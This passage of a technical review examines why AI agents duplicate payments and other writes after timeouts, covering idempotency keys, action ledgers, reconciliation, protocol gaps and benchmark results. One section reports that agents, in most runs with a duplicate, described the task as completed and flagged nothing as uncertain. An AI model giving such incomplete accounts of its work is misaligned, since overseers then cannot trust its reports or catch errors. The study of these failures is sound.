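All of these problems affect ordinary software too. But an ordinary client keeps the request it sent and resends it unchanged, so a service that compares requests has a fair chance of recognising the copy.

A model writes a new request each time it retries, and the wording can change. Its first payment might have the reference "Invoice 1042" and its second "INV-1042, retry after timeout". In the example with 27 requests, the bank could receive nine copies each of three differently worded payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that even with randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can lead to different text. The paper found that agents restored to an earlier point in their work write slightly different requests, which services then accept as new. The usual protections against duplicates fail here because they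 work only when the caller repeats a request exactly.

The agent can change its plan as well as its wording. In Li's repeated runs of identical situations, the agent's first step after a timeout differed in 18% of cases. This flexibility can be useful because an agent, unlike a network client, can decide to read a list of payments or ask an operator. But it may also make its next attempt through a different tool. If a bank transfer to a supplier times out, the agent might pay with the company's credit card instead. If the transfer then goes through late, the supplier is paid twice, but the bank and card statements each show only one payment, so checking either account alone would not reveal the duplicate.

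## How does an idempotency key prevent duplicates, and where does it fall short?

An idempotency key lets a service recognise a retry without guessing from its content. The sender creates a unique identifier for a payment and attaches it to every attempt. If the bank has already paid under that identifier, it returns the original confirmation without paying again.

### The steps

For the $1,200 invoice, the procedure is:

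1. The harness creates a key and saves it before sending the first payment request.
2. The bank reserves the key in a single operation that fails if the key already exists.
3. The bank moves the money.
4. The bank stores the result under the key and sends it to the harness.
5. If no answer arrives, the harness sends the same request again with the same key.

What the bank does with each request depends on what it has stored under the key:

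| What the bank finds under the key | What it does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Reserves the key, pays and stores the result |
| The same request, still in progress | Returns an error, and the sender can try again later |
| The same request, finished | Returns the stored result without paying |
| A request with different content | Returns an error without paying |

The key has to exist before the first attempt because that attempt may still be in the bank's queue when the harness retries. If the queued request has no key, the bank can't use a key on the retry to match the two. Munjal's conference slides on building tools for agents likewise have the caller create the key before the first attempt and reuse it on every retry.

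The key also has to survive a crash of the harness. *Advanced error handling*, from the documentation of the payment processor Stripe, explains that Stripe's client software can create keys for its own retries. An application that retries across separate calls or after a restart has to create and save a key itself.

Step 2 has to check for the key and reserve it in a single operation because two copies of a request can arrive together. If the bank looked up the key first and recorded it afterwards, both lookups could find nothing and the bank could pay twice. With a single operation, only one copy can reserve the key. Stripe answers the other with error code 409 while the first is still running, and advises the sender to wait and repeat the request with the same key. A model that treats the 409 as an ordinary failure and retries with a new key could still pay twice.

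The check for different content catches keys reused by mistake. Without it, an agent that sent April's payment under March's key would get March's confirmation, and April's bill would stay unpaid. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes this check as comparing the new request's parameters with the original's.

The bank can also crash after moving the money but before storing the result. Munjal recommends saving the effect and the key in one database transaction, so that the database keeps either both or neither. This works for changes within the service's own database. If the service also has to call another company's system to send the money, it can still crash after the money is sent but before recording it, as a workflow engine can.

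### How long a key lasts

Services keep keys for a limited time. In the older version of its interface, Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. If a request arrives with a deleted key, Stripe treats it as new and executes it. The newer version has a 30-day window. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing software company Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes.

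These limits matter more for agents than for ordinary network clients, which usually give up within seconds or minutes. Suppose a payment times out on Friday afternoon, the harness stops, and somebody restarts it on Monday. The harness resends the right key, but a service that keeps keys for 24 hours may have deleted it and would then pay the supplier a second time. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The sender should look up the payment instead and, if that doesn't settle it, contact Stripe support before trying again.

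A harness should therefore save the time of the first attempt along with the key. Otherwise, after a restart, it cannot determine whether the key will still prevent a duplicate payment.

### Why a key is enough

Li's Proposition 2 shows that a key can give the guarantee that read-backs can't. It concerns a simple policy, which is to send the request again with the same key until the service acknowledges it. This policy executes the action exactly once if the service meets three conditions:

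- It executes each key at most once.
- It returns the original outcome to repeats.
- If a batch stops partway, a repeat with the same key continues from where it stopped.

The bank makes the payment exactly once. Every request that could move the money carries the same key, including the first attempt, all retries, and any late or redelivered copies. The bank executes each key at most once, so it makes the payment at most once. The sender keeps trying until it receives an acknowledgement, which the bank sends only if it has made the payment, so the bank makes the payment at least once.

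Li distinguishes five things that may have happened to the first request. The policy works in all of them:

| What happened to the first request | What happens after a retry with the same key | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost it | The bank pays | 1 |
| The bank paid, but the network lost the confirmation | The bank returns the stored confirmation | 1 |
| It is still in the queue | The bank executes one copy and doesn't pay for the other | 1 |
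| The network delivered it twice | The bank has executed one copy and returns its result | 1 |
| The bank stopped halfway through a batch | The bank continues with the unpaid invoices | 1 per invoice |

With an idempotency key, the sender doesn't need to know which row describes its situation, so a payment list that is slow to update or a request stuck in a queue can't mislead it.

The condition about batches is easy to overlook. If the bank stops after paying five of ten invoices, restarting the whole batch pays those five twice, but refusing the repeat because the key already exists leaves the other five unpaid.

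The proof also assumes that the key never expires and that an acknowledgement eventually arrives. Stripe's older interface can break both assumptions. If a request fails with a server error (code 500) after execution begins, Stripe stores the error and returns it for every retry, even though the payment may have gone through. A harness that followed Li's policy literally would keep getting the error until Stripe deleted the key, and its next attempt could then pay again. Stripe tells senders to treat the outcome as unknown and investigate. Its newer interface is closer to Li's conditions because a retry tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated result.

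The sender can also break the guarantee. In Li's tests, offering keys on every write lowered duplicates from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. Some agents added "-retry1" to the old key, which is a sensible label for a second attempt but makes the service treat the payment as new. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

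### What makes two actions the same?

To assign one key to each intended action, the harness has to know which tool calls belong to the same action. Li's proposition assumes it knows this, but working it out is the hardest part of using keys.

A random key avoids comparing content altogether. Stripe suggests this method, and it works as long as the sender creates the key once and reuses it. How much it protects depends on which part of the system creates it. Suppose the model, the harness and the network client each make three attempts, so that the bank receives 27 requests, and the bank accepts keys:

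| Who creates the key | Different keys | Most payments possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 27 |
| The network client, each time the harness calls it | 9 | 9 |
| The harness, for each tool call from the model | 3 | 3 |
| The accounts system, for each invoice | 1 | 1 |

Giving each tool call its own key stops every duplicate that the harness or the client would cause. But if the model plans the payment again after an error, it makes a new tool call. The harness gives that call a new key, so the bank has no reason to treat it as a repeat.

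One way to connect these calls is to compute the key from the request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends a hash of the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. A hash is a short code computed from data, and the same data always gives the same code. AWS warns against using a timestamp or random identifier created at the time of the retry, because the retry then gets a different key from the original.

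In the invoice example, a hash can make two separate payments look like duplicates. If one workflow pays for both the March and April deliveries, and neither request includes an invoice number, the request bodies are identical, and so are their keys. When the agent tries to pay for April, the system returns March's stored result. The supplier doesn't receive the $1,200 for April, but the agent gets a confirmation that looks normal. Separate workflows would avoid this because their identifiers differ.

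The same key design can also cause the opposite mistake. If the model rewords the payment reference on a retry, the hash changes and the bank pays again.

Leaving irrelevant parts of a request out of the key reduces the second problem. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a tool format in which the developer lists the fields that form the key. A payment tool could list the supplier and invoice number and leave out the free-text reference. Choosing the fields is harder for an email tool. Two messages to the same customer with the same subject may be duplicates or separate weekly reminders, and the developer of a general email tool can't know which.

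The best key for the invoice is based on the purpose of the payment, such as "supplier 17, invoice 1042". Stripe gives a similar example, in which a shopping cart's identifier prevents a customer from submitting the same order twice. Such a key stays the same if the model rewords the request or another agent takes over. But somebody has to define it in a way that covers unusual cases. If the company pays the invoice in two instalments of $600, a key with only the invoice number blocks the second one. A payment that definitely failed may also need a second attempt, but a service that stores errors will return the old failure if the key is reused. Somebody then has to decide when to use a new key. Stripe advises using one for a corrected request only after establishing that the original did not succeed and isn't still running.

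A purpose-based key can also trigger the check for different content. If the model's second request has the same key but a new reference line, the bank returns an error. This prevents a duplicate, but the agent doesn't get the original confirmation. The harness can avoid the error by saving the first request with its key and resending it unchanged, whatever the model writes on the retry.

An idempotency key doesn't prevent a duplicate if the agent switches services. A bank that has stored the key "supplier 17, invoice 1042" can't stop the agent from paying the same invoice again by credit card, because the card company has its own list of keys. Only a record on the agent's side can link the two payments.

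### Actions no developer anticipated

In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) raise the more basic objection that developers have nowhere to attach a key when agents choose their actions during a run. They studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. The agents decide as they work which files to write, packages to install and databases to fill, so developers don't know these actions when they write the platform's code.

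The platform had idempotency keys for one kind of action, the recovery attempts it starts after a failure. Each key combined the failure with the recovery strategy and its version, among other things, and the database rejected a second attempt with the same key. This worked, but only because somebody had anticipated that kind of action. Package installations, database writes and calls to model providers had no such protection.

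The incident they present as duplicate harm is weaker evidence than it appears. An event log kept entries from earlier test runs, so a test that expected one event found three and failed. The component being tested worked correctly and published nothing twice. The incident shows that side effects can outlast the run that caused them, but an idempotency key on each event wouldn't have fixed the test, because the extra events were real ones from earlier runs.

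The objection is also less serious for agents with a fixed set of tools. On this platform, agents have seven tools and no direct access to the command line. A harness can attach a key to each call even if it cannot predict the calls, and whoever writes a payment tool knows that it moves money. The objection is strongest where an agent can write and run its own programs. A script might send 200 emails in a single tool call, and a key for that call would not prevent a duplicate if the script itself retried a message.

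Shaikh and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of each side effect and comparing it with the fingerprints of later ones, but they haven't built this part. The platform already computes an identifier for each saved change, but it includes the transaction's own number, so identical changes in two transactions get different identifiers. Leaving the number out would let the platform recognise repeats, but two intended changes with identical content could then also share a fingerprint, as the March and April payments did.

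### The action ledger

An action ledger is the harness's own record of each action to be taken, what it sent and what the service confirmed. For the invoice, the harness writes an entry with the key and the full request, marks the entry as in progress, and only then sends the payment. When the bank's confirmation arrives, the harness marks the entry as completed.

After a crash, the harness checks the ledger. If the entry is complete, the harness returns the saved result and sends nothing. If the entry is still in progress, the harness can't tell whether it sent the request, because a crash just before sending leaves the same entry as a crash just after. It then has to compare its record with the bank's, which engineers call reconciliation.

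*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested how much each of these parts contributes. A small program carried out tool calls against a simulated service with three operations: adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case from one state to another. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them so that every version of the program received the same requests. Xu then introduced ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost responses, repeated requests and failures to save records. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

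The full program combined a ledger, keys that the service honoured and reconciliation. Its key was a hash of an action identifier and the request's content. Xu compared it with three simpler programs that had none of these protections, and with versions of the full program that lacked one part or group of parts. The main counts were the same on both platforms:

| Program | Repeated side effects | What happened after a fault |
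|---|---|---|
| Three simpler programs | 117 of 200 trials for each | They had no way to recover |
| Full program | 0 of 200 | It recovered in 300 of 300 trials |
| Full program without the ledger | 0 of 300 | It recovered in 200 of 300 trials |
| Full program without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | The outcome stayed unknown in 100 of 100 crashes after the action |

In the trials without reconciliation, the program caused no duplicates, but after each crash it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. In the invoice example, the supplier would have its money, but the accounts agent would be stuck with an unfinished job. Somebody might then pay the supplier again by another route, which the bank's key could not prevent.

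The result follows almost directly from the design, since a program that never queries the service about an interrupted action has almost no way to learn its outcome. The experiment is still useful because it separates two properties that people often treat as one. Removing the ledger produced the opposite problem. In all 170 relevant trials, the service had carried out the action but the program had no completed record of it.

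Xu's later trials with lost or delayed responses also show why counting repeated side effects overstates the harm. Each simpler program repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, but in 34 of these the action was a ticket update, and repeating one may leave the ticket unchanged. None of the programs changed a case's state twice, because the service accepted the change only if the case was still in its earlier state. A precondition like this can replace a key. For instance, an accounts system could accept "pay invoice 1042 if its status is unpaid" as a single operation.

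The extra protection reduced the program's speed to roughly one-seventh. On Linux, the full program completed about 42 actions per second, compared with 319 for the simplest one, and on Windows it completed 3, compared with about 21. The extra delay on Windows was typically about a tenth of a second, although it exceeded a second in the slowest cases. This hardly matters for an agent that pays a few invoices an hour, but it would matter for a system that sends thousands of messages a minute.

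The full program also marked an action as complete only if it had saved a record of the evidence. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions on each platform remained unresolved. This may be the right choice for payments, but a storage failure, such as a full disk, can leave paid invoices looking unpaid.

Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, and Xu also built the programs and the service they called. The thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are much less varied than their number suggests. The service also answered queries reliably. The delay faults held up only the response, not the action, so the trials didn't test reconciliation on Li's case of a payment still waiting in a queue. If the bank answers "not found" in that case, the harness can safely resend the request with the original key, but it can't assume the payment failed.

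### What tool protocols require

Stripe's older API accepts an idempotency key on every request that creates or changes something. But an agent often reaches a service through a tool written by someone else, and the key helps only if that tool passes it on.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no standard idempotency key among the changes in the protocol's most recent version, from July 2026. One change makes keys more important, because a client whose connection breaks can no longer reconnect and collect the messages it missed. The request is lost, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier. Because the identifier changes, the service can't use it as an idempotency key to recognise the retry.

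The first request may also keep running after its connection breaks. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation, but says only that the server "should" stop work as soon as practical.

A call is also repeated when a tool needs more information from the user partway through. The server returns a question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer and a new identifier. A badly written payment tool that charged the card before asking for a delivery address would charge it again when the answer arrived. The software company TinyFish's newsletter *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Whether the second call repeats the work depends on the tool's own code.

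Tool developers can still add protection within the protocol by making the key an ordinary argument of the tool, as Li did in the tests where every write accepted one. They can also split a payment into two calls. The first creates a draft and returns its identifier, and the second pays that draft. The service lets each draft be paid only once. Retrying the first call might leave an unused draft, but no money moves until the second.

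Similarly, an optional extension for long tasks lets the server give the client an identifier for checking a task's progress. But if the connection breaks before the identifier arrives, the client can't check the task, and the latest version has removed the command that listed existing tasks.

Li argues that protocols should include a standard key for writes that aren't safe to repeat, a status query for every write, and a stated limit on how long a request can stay in progress. In Pan and Hou's format, which developers can use on top of the Model Context Protocol, tools that change data already take a key from the caller. Neither proposal specifies who decides whether two calls have the same purpose, but a standard field would at least provide a place to record that decision.

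### Refunds and other ways to undo an action

If a duplicate gets through anyway, the remaining option is compensation, which means taking another action to reverse the duplicate's effect. For example, the agent can ask the supplier to refund the extra $1,200 or delete the second copy of an announcement.

Database researchers extended this idea to long jobs with a design called a saga, which divides a job into steps, each with its own compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. For example, if an order reserves stock, charges the customer and then fails to book a courier, the system might refund the charge and release the stock. Li lists SagaLLM and Atomix among recent systems that bring transactions or compensation to language-model agents.

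An action that compensates for a duplicate, such as a refund, can itself be duplicated. If a refund request times out and the agent repeats it, the customer may get two refunds. Li's simulated billing service avoids this by making refunds idempotent, so refunding the same charge again has no further effect. The agent also has to choose the right charge. One of Li's tasks asks it to refund a duplicate while keeping the original, and refunding the original counts as damage to an unrelated record. Even if the amounts are the same, the invoice and receipt may refer to the original charge.

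A payment that commits late is harder to reverse because the agent may finish before there is anything to refund. Someone has to compare the bank's records with the ledger later, or the duplicate will remain until the supplier mentions it.

Some actions cannot really be undone. An agent that emails a customer twice can send an apology, but that only adds a third message. Li describes AgentRewind, a system that restores an agent's context and files to an earlier point but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. If the agent reaches such a call again, the system replays the recorded result instead of repeating the call.

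## How often do current agents duplicate actions, and what lowers the rate?

Experiments can measure how often an action happens more than once when a particular fault affects an agent's request, but published incidents can't provide an overall rate of duplicates. The most detailed results come from Li's LIMBO benchmark, with 25,930 test runs on models available in September 2026.

### Six services and twelve faults

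The simulated company in LIMBO has six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li gives the agents jobs from twelve templates, such as billing two or three customers and notifying the finance team, or rolling out an urgent fix, which takes about ten writes. Every instruction ends with a request to perform each action exactly once.

Eleven kinds of write are unsafe to repeat, and of these, only charging a card and posting on Mastodon accept an idempotency key. Some services are slow to update their lists of past actions, and the social network X has no such list.

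In each run, Li attaches at most one fault to one chosen write. The twelve faults fall into these groups:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request (2 versions) | A timeout or server error | Nothing |
| Lost confirmation | A timeout | The action took effect |
| Misleading error | A server error | The action took effect |
| Late commit (2 versions) | A timeout | The action takes effect after 90 seconds, or after 40 seconds to two hours |
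| Partial batch | A timeout | The first half of the batch took effect |
| Redelivery | An ordinary confirmation | The action took effect twice |
| Plain failure (4 versions) | An error that clearly means the request failed | Nothing |

Every model faces the same fault at the same point in the same job. The agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a human operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent finishes with a report that lists any actions it is unsure about. A program compares the service's record of executed actions with what the task required, so no language model acts as judge.

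Li ran nine models from five companies in a simple harness, and four of those models in three harnesses that people use for real work: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

### Duplicates by type of fault

Li groups six of the models as "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, and two as weaker. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
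|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | 56% | about 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, OpenAI's older gpt-4.1, did worse than all of these but completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

When no fault occurred, the agents made almost no duplicates. When the request had actually failed, they duplicated the action in 0.6% of runs and completed 99% of the tasks, so the low duplicate rate after lost confirmations isn't due to agents refusing to retry.

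Frontier models handle a lost confirmation well because they nearly always check whether the request went through before resending anything. This check fails with a late commit because it finds nothing while the request is still pending. In 297 runs with a late commit, the agent resent the request within a minute, and 69% of these runs ended with a duplicate. In another 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended with a duplicate, nearly always because the service's list was also slow to update. Of the 84 runs in which the agent never resent the request, about 1% went wrong.

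Models differ a good deal on late commits. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra duplicated the action in 25% of runs (margin 13% to 42%) and xAI's grok-4.7 in 72% (55% to 85%). The margins are wide because there were so few templates, but they don't overlap, so the gap between these two models is probably real. The order of the models in between is uncertain.

Eight models have a redelivery rate of 74% or 75% because the rate reflects the mix of writes in Li's task list, not differences between models. About a quarter of the writes that a fault could hit either accept an idempotency key or are harmless to repeat. The other three quarters end in a duplicate whatever the model does, because the agent gets no sign of a redelivery. The rate would have been lower for every model if more of the simulated company's writes had accepted keys.

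If writes with keys are almost never duplicated, the late-commit rate of 56% across all runs means roughly three in four of the runs where a duplicate was possible. grok-4.7's rate of 72% is close to the highest possible for a model that uses every available key.

Li also estimated how much each factor contributes to the differences between runs. For lost confirmations, which an immediate read-back can resolve, the choice of model accounts for 53% of the explained variation. For late commits and redeliveries, the service's rules on keys and lists account for 81% and the model for 8%. A better model could therefore help a company whose agents mostly meet lost confirmations, but a service that accepts keys would help much more with late commits and redeliveries.

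### When a read-back is worse than none

Li found that frontier models, surprisingly, duplicated writes least often when they had no list to check. When a write had taken effect or was about to, despite an error, they duplicated it 13% of the time with no list, 28% with an up-to-date list, and 31% with a list that was slow to update.

The difference comes from how the agents checked whether the action had happened. Agents without a list asked the operator, who knew the answer, in 87% of runs. Those with a list read it in about 90% of runs and took an empty result as proof that the action had not happened.

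Slow lists also misled agents when the action had already happened. In runs where the confirmation was lost and the agent had checked before resending, Li found duplicates 13.4% of the time with slow lists and 0.8% with current ones.

These results suggest that an agent needs to know what an empty list can and can't rule out. When Li deleted every statement about delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in matched runs. The results don't show that services should remove their lists. When a confirmation is lost, a current list almost eliminates duplicates and saves the agent a 15-minute wait for a person. The 13% figure also depends on an operator who is always right, and it comes from a single social network.

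### Retries, reminders and guards

Li tried several remedies with four models, three of them frontier models and one weaker. These are the average rates of exactly-once success in runs with a fault:

| Remedy | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Reliability advice in the model's instructions | 75% |
| A request to reflect after every error | 71% |
| Automatic retries by the client | 50% |
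| A read-back by the harness before any identical retry | 72% |
| A guard that combines several protections | 76% |
| Perfect knowledge of which pending requests will take effect | 87% |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 99% |

Automatic retries caused the most duplicates. Li used a common default setting, in which the client repeats a request up to three times after a timeout or server error. Every lost confirmation then led to a duplicate before the model received any message about it. The strong models lost their advantage, and all four models had duplicate rates between 48% and 51%.

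The guard is a program of under 200 lines that sits between the agent and the services. It attaches keys where a service accepts them and checks whether a timed-out write took effect before allowing an identical one. If a list is slow, it checks again after the stated delay. If it can't check, it blocks the repeat and asks the agent to contact the operator. It also adds a note to the model's prompt that the outcome is unknown.

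With the guard, mai-code-1.1-flash, the weaker model in the group, improved from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%, presumably because it already did most of what the guard does.

For OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, duplicates from late commits rose from 50% to 71% with the guard. The guard's note stated that it would verify before any identical retry. The model then asked the operator in only 3% of these runs, down from 12%, and checked and resent in 88%, up from 59%. The guard couldn't detect pending requests either, so it didn't stop the duplicates. Li recommends that a guard attach keys silently, or state the uncertainty without claiming to resolve it.

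The row for perfect knowledge describes a hypothetical client that can read the bank's queue. Even this client reached only 87%, and nearly all of its remaining duplicates were redeliveries of writes without keys.

### Keys on every write

Li then changed the services so that every write that is unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and changed nothing else. This change alone, without the guard, accounts for the fall in duplicates from 28% to 4%. The drop was largest for the two faults that a read-back can't resolve:

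| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading error | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Each tool's description explained the keys in a sentence, and agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault without being told to. Reusing the key correctly mattered just as much. In 432 cases of late commits, the agent resent the request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. Of 56 other cases where the first attempt had no key, 68% ended in a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action.

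The result also held in the commercial harnesses. With the original services, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol duplicated actions in 35% to 37% of runs in each of the four harnesses, including the simple one. When every write had a key, the rate was 0% in all four.

Li's conclusion that the harness barely matters is true of the harnesses tested but too broad as a general rule. The test removed some of their differences by giving them the same instructions and, where possible, restricting them to the simulated company's tools. A harness can also retry actions automatically, as happened in the earlier experiment, and one that silently repeated writes would matter a great deal.

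### How long an agent would have to wait

Since read-backs fail when they come too early, Li also tested a harness that waits for a set time after the original request, plus the list's known delay, before it checks and allows a retry. The results depend on how long requests can stay pending:

| Policy | Exactly-once success, every delay 90 seconds | Exactly-once success, delays of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time per run with the longer delays |
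|---|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait was enough for 99%, and the average run took 3.8 minutes, about one minute longer than without the policy. Waiting worked even better than keys, because some agents misused their keys and a wait enforced by the harness is harder to misuse. Waiting is a good remedy if a bank publishes a short limit on how long a payment can stay pending.

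Without such a limit, waiting works poorly. An hour's wait still left duplicates in 16% of runs with the longer delays. Li chose the range of delays, so the 84% figure is weak evidence about any real bank.

### Instructions and final reports

The request to do everything exactly once might have made the agents unusually careful, so Li removed it and repeated the runs with six models. For faults that an agent can resolve by reading back the result, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The duplicate rate for late commits rose from 58% to 71%, and the rate for redeliveries barely changed.

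Few people who ask an agent to pay an invoice tell it to do so exactly once, so the higher figures are probably closer to ordinary use. That instruction is easy to add and worth including. By contrast, two rewrites of the general instructions had almost no effect, and an explicit warning that a write was not idempotent didn't lower the duplicate rate (24% with the warning, 22% without).

Agents seldom reported their duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate in the main experiment, the agent described the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Someone who read only the final report would have had no reason to check the accounts, so the reports are nearly useless for finding duplicates. They aren't necessarily dishonest, since an agent often has no evidence of the second payment when it writes the report.

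Li also looked at whether agents take more care with actions they can't undo. After an unclear error, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no evidence of extra caution with irreversible actions.

### What other experiments found

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which Li describes and builds on, introduced paired timeouts. Sun gave five models the same timeout in two versions of a situation, one where the action had taken effect and one where it hadn't. The situations came from 81 templates for software engineering work. When the models had neither a stable key nor a way to query the request's status, they blindly repeated the request about half the time.

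Sun's blind retry rate of one half is far above the 0.5% duplicate rate that Li reports for frontier models after a lost confirmation. The studies used different models and different measures, and a blind retry causes no duplicate if the first request never took effect. But most of Li's agents had a list they could check, and Sun's results improved once the models had something similar. Both studies suggest that agents check when their tools let them. Sun didn't test slow lists, where checking goes wrong.

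*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* reports the most favourable results for checking before a retry. The researchers ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. With frequent faults, their checking program cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. With few faults, it cut the shares from 20% and 32%, respectively, to zero.

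The comparison overstates the program's advantage, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Few current agents would do that by default. When Li rebuilt the same kind of check and compared it with agents that could choose their own actions, average exactly-once success stayed at 72%, though the weaker model gained three percentage points. Checking in the harness therefore seems to help mainly models that don't check on their own.

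The samples are also small, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but two of its six comparisons have p-values above the usual 0.05 threshold (0.0502 and 0.0622). In a separate test, an agent that checked and never retried had fewer duplicates (20% versus 28%) and completed more tasks than one that checked and then retried if necessary. One test at one fault level is weak evidence for giving up retries, but it fits Li's finding that agents that never re-sent a late request were almost always safe.

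Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026) uses scripted agents, which follow fixed rules and contain no language model. According to Li, it compares several retry systems against a hidden record of effects and argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the actions, not on the prompt. It also found that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries. Scripted agents can show whether a mechanism works, but not how often a real model would use it properly. Li's 432 retries without a duplicate provide that missing evidence. However, Li's results don't fully support the paper's argument, because removing one sentence from the prompt nearly doubled duplicates among weaker models on the easier faults.

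*UndoBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on twelve workflows. Client-side keys improved only modestly on plain retries, so the researchers made the server recognise repeats in every workflow, and then counted no duplicates in 960 runs. Some runs still failed for other reasons, such as a tool call that the program couldn't read.

Liu and colleagues found that models don't always pick the right key. They told a model that a request had timed out, gave it the original key and the rules for using it, and in some cases also showed it a second, invalid key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second one a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A stray key could come from an old log or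 an example in the prompt, which is another reason to let the harness assign the keys.

In a related test, Liu and colleagues asked gpt-5.6-sol for a single decision after a timeout, and it declined to retry in all 128 cases. In LIMBO, where it could make up to forty tool calls, the same model duplicated 65% of late requests. The tasks and settings differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model that passes a one-question test may still resend a payment a few steps later.

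### From test results to real rates

All these percentages apply after a fault has occurred. To estimate duplicates in real use, one also needs to know how often each fault occurs. If an agent makes *N* writes, a share *f*ᵢ of them meets fault *i*, and the agent duplicates a share *d*ᵢ of those, the expected number of writes with a duplicate is

*N* · (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …).

LIMBO measures the *d* values for its simulated services, but nobody seems to have published the *f* values for real ones. Suppose an accounts agent sends 10,000 payments without keys, and ten of them time out although the bank executes them. If all ten are lost confirmations, the duplicate rate is 0.5% and the expected number of duplicates is 0.05, or one in every 200,000 payments. If all ten are late commits, the rate is 56% and the expected number is between five and six. The estimate therefore varies by a factor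 of about a hundred with the mix of lost confirmations and late commits, which the experiment can't measure.

Late commits like Li's may be fairly rare. Many real timeouts come from requests that finish just a few seconds later, whereas the shortest delay in LIMBO is 40 seconds. An agent that reads a current list after those few seconds will find the payment. But Li suspects that many real services offer fewer keys than the simulated company does, which would raise the rates for late commits and redeliveries. A company could measure its own rates by recording every timeout and comparing its ledger with the bank's records a day later.

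The simulated operator may also be more reliable than a real one, who could be asleep or looking at the same out-of-date list as the agent. Li tested an operator who never answers, and the duplicate rate hardly changed (26%, against 28% with answers). But an operator who wrongly says that the payment failed could cause a duplicate, and LIMBO doesn't test this.

Li registered the main predictions before the first experiment, and some of them failed. The harness explained almost none of the variation, although Li had predicted at least 10%, and the guard alone didn't bring duplicates down to the predicted 2%. Li later added the tests of keys on every write, of waiting and of the missing "exactly once" sentence, as well as the split between faults that a read-back can and can't resolve. These later results deserve more doubt, because a researcher can keep trying new analyses until something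 striking turns up.

That matters little for the finding about keys, because the effect is very large, the runs compare identical situations, a proof explains why it should occur, and *UndoBench* found much the same with other tasks. The split of 53% and 81% is more fragile because it depends on which models and services Li happened to include. Another weak model or a few more keys would have changed both numbers.

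## Why do agents get stuck in loops, and what stops them?

Li's test harness ended every run after forty tool calls, so no agent in those experiments could loop indefinitely. Many agents in ordinary use have no such limit, or have one that doesn't work. A loop can start because the program contains a path that repeats forever, because the model keeps choosing the same step, or because agents keep triggering each other. These causes often combine. For example, a model that keeps requesting the same payment does far more damage if its program runs until the model reports success than if the program stops after three attempts.

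### Programs with no effective limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study of infinite agentic loops by Hou and colleagues, applies a strict test for an effective limit. A loop that ends only when the model stops calling tools has an exit but no effective limit, because the model might never stop calling them.

Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions sends requests to models from the company Moonshot, and in simplified form it works like this:

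```
finish_reason = none
while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
    reply = the model's answer to the conversation
    finish_reason = the label attached to reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the tool is web search:
            add the call and a tool message to the conversation
        else:
            break
return reply
```

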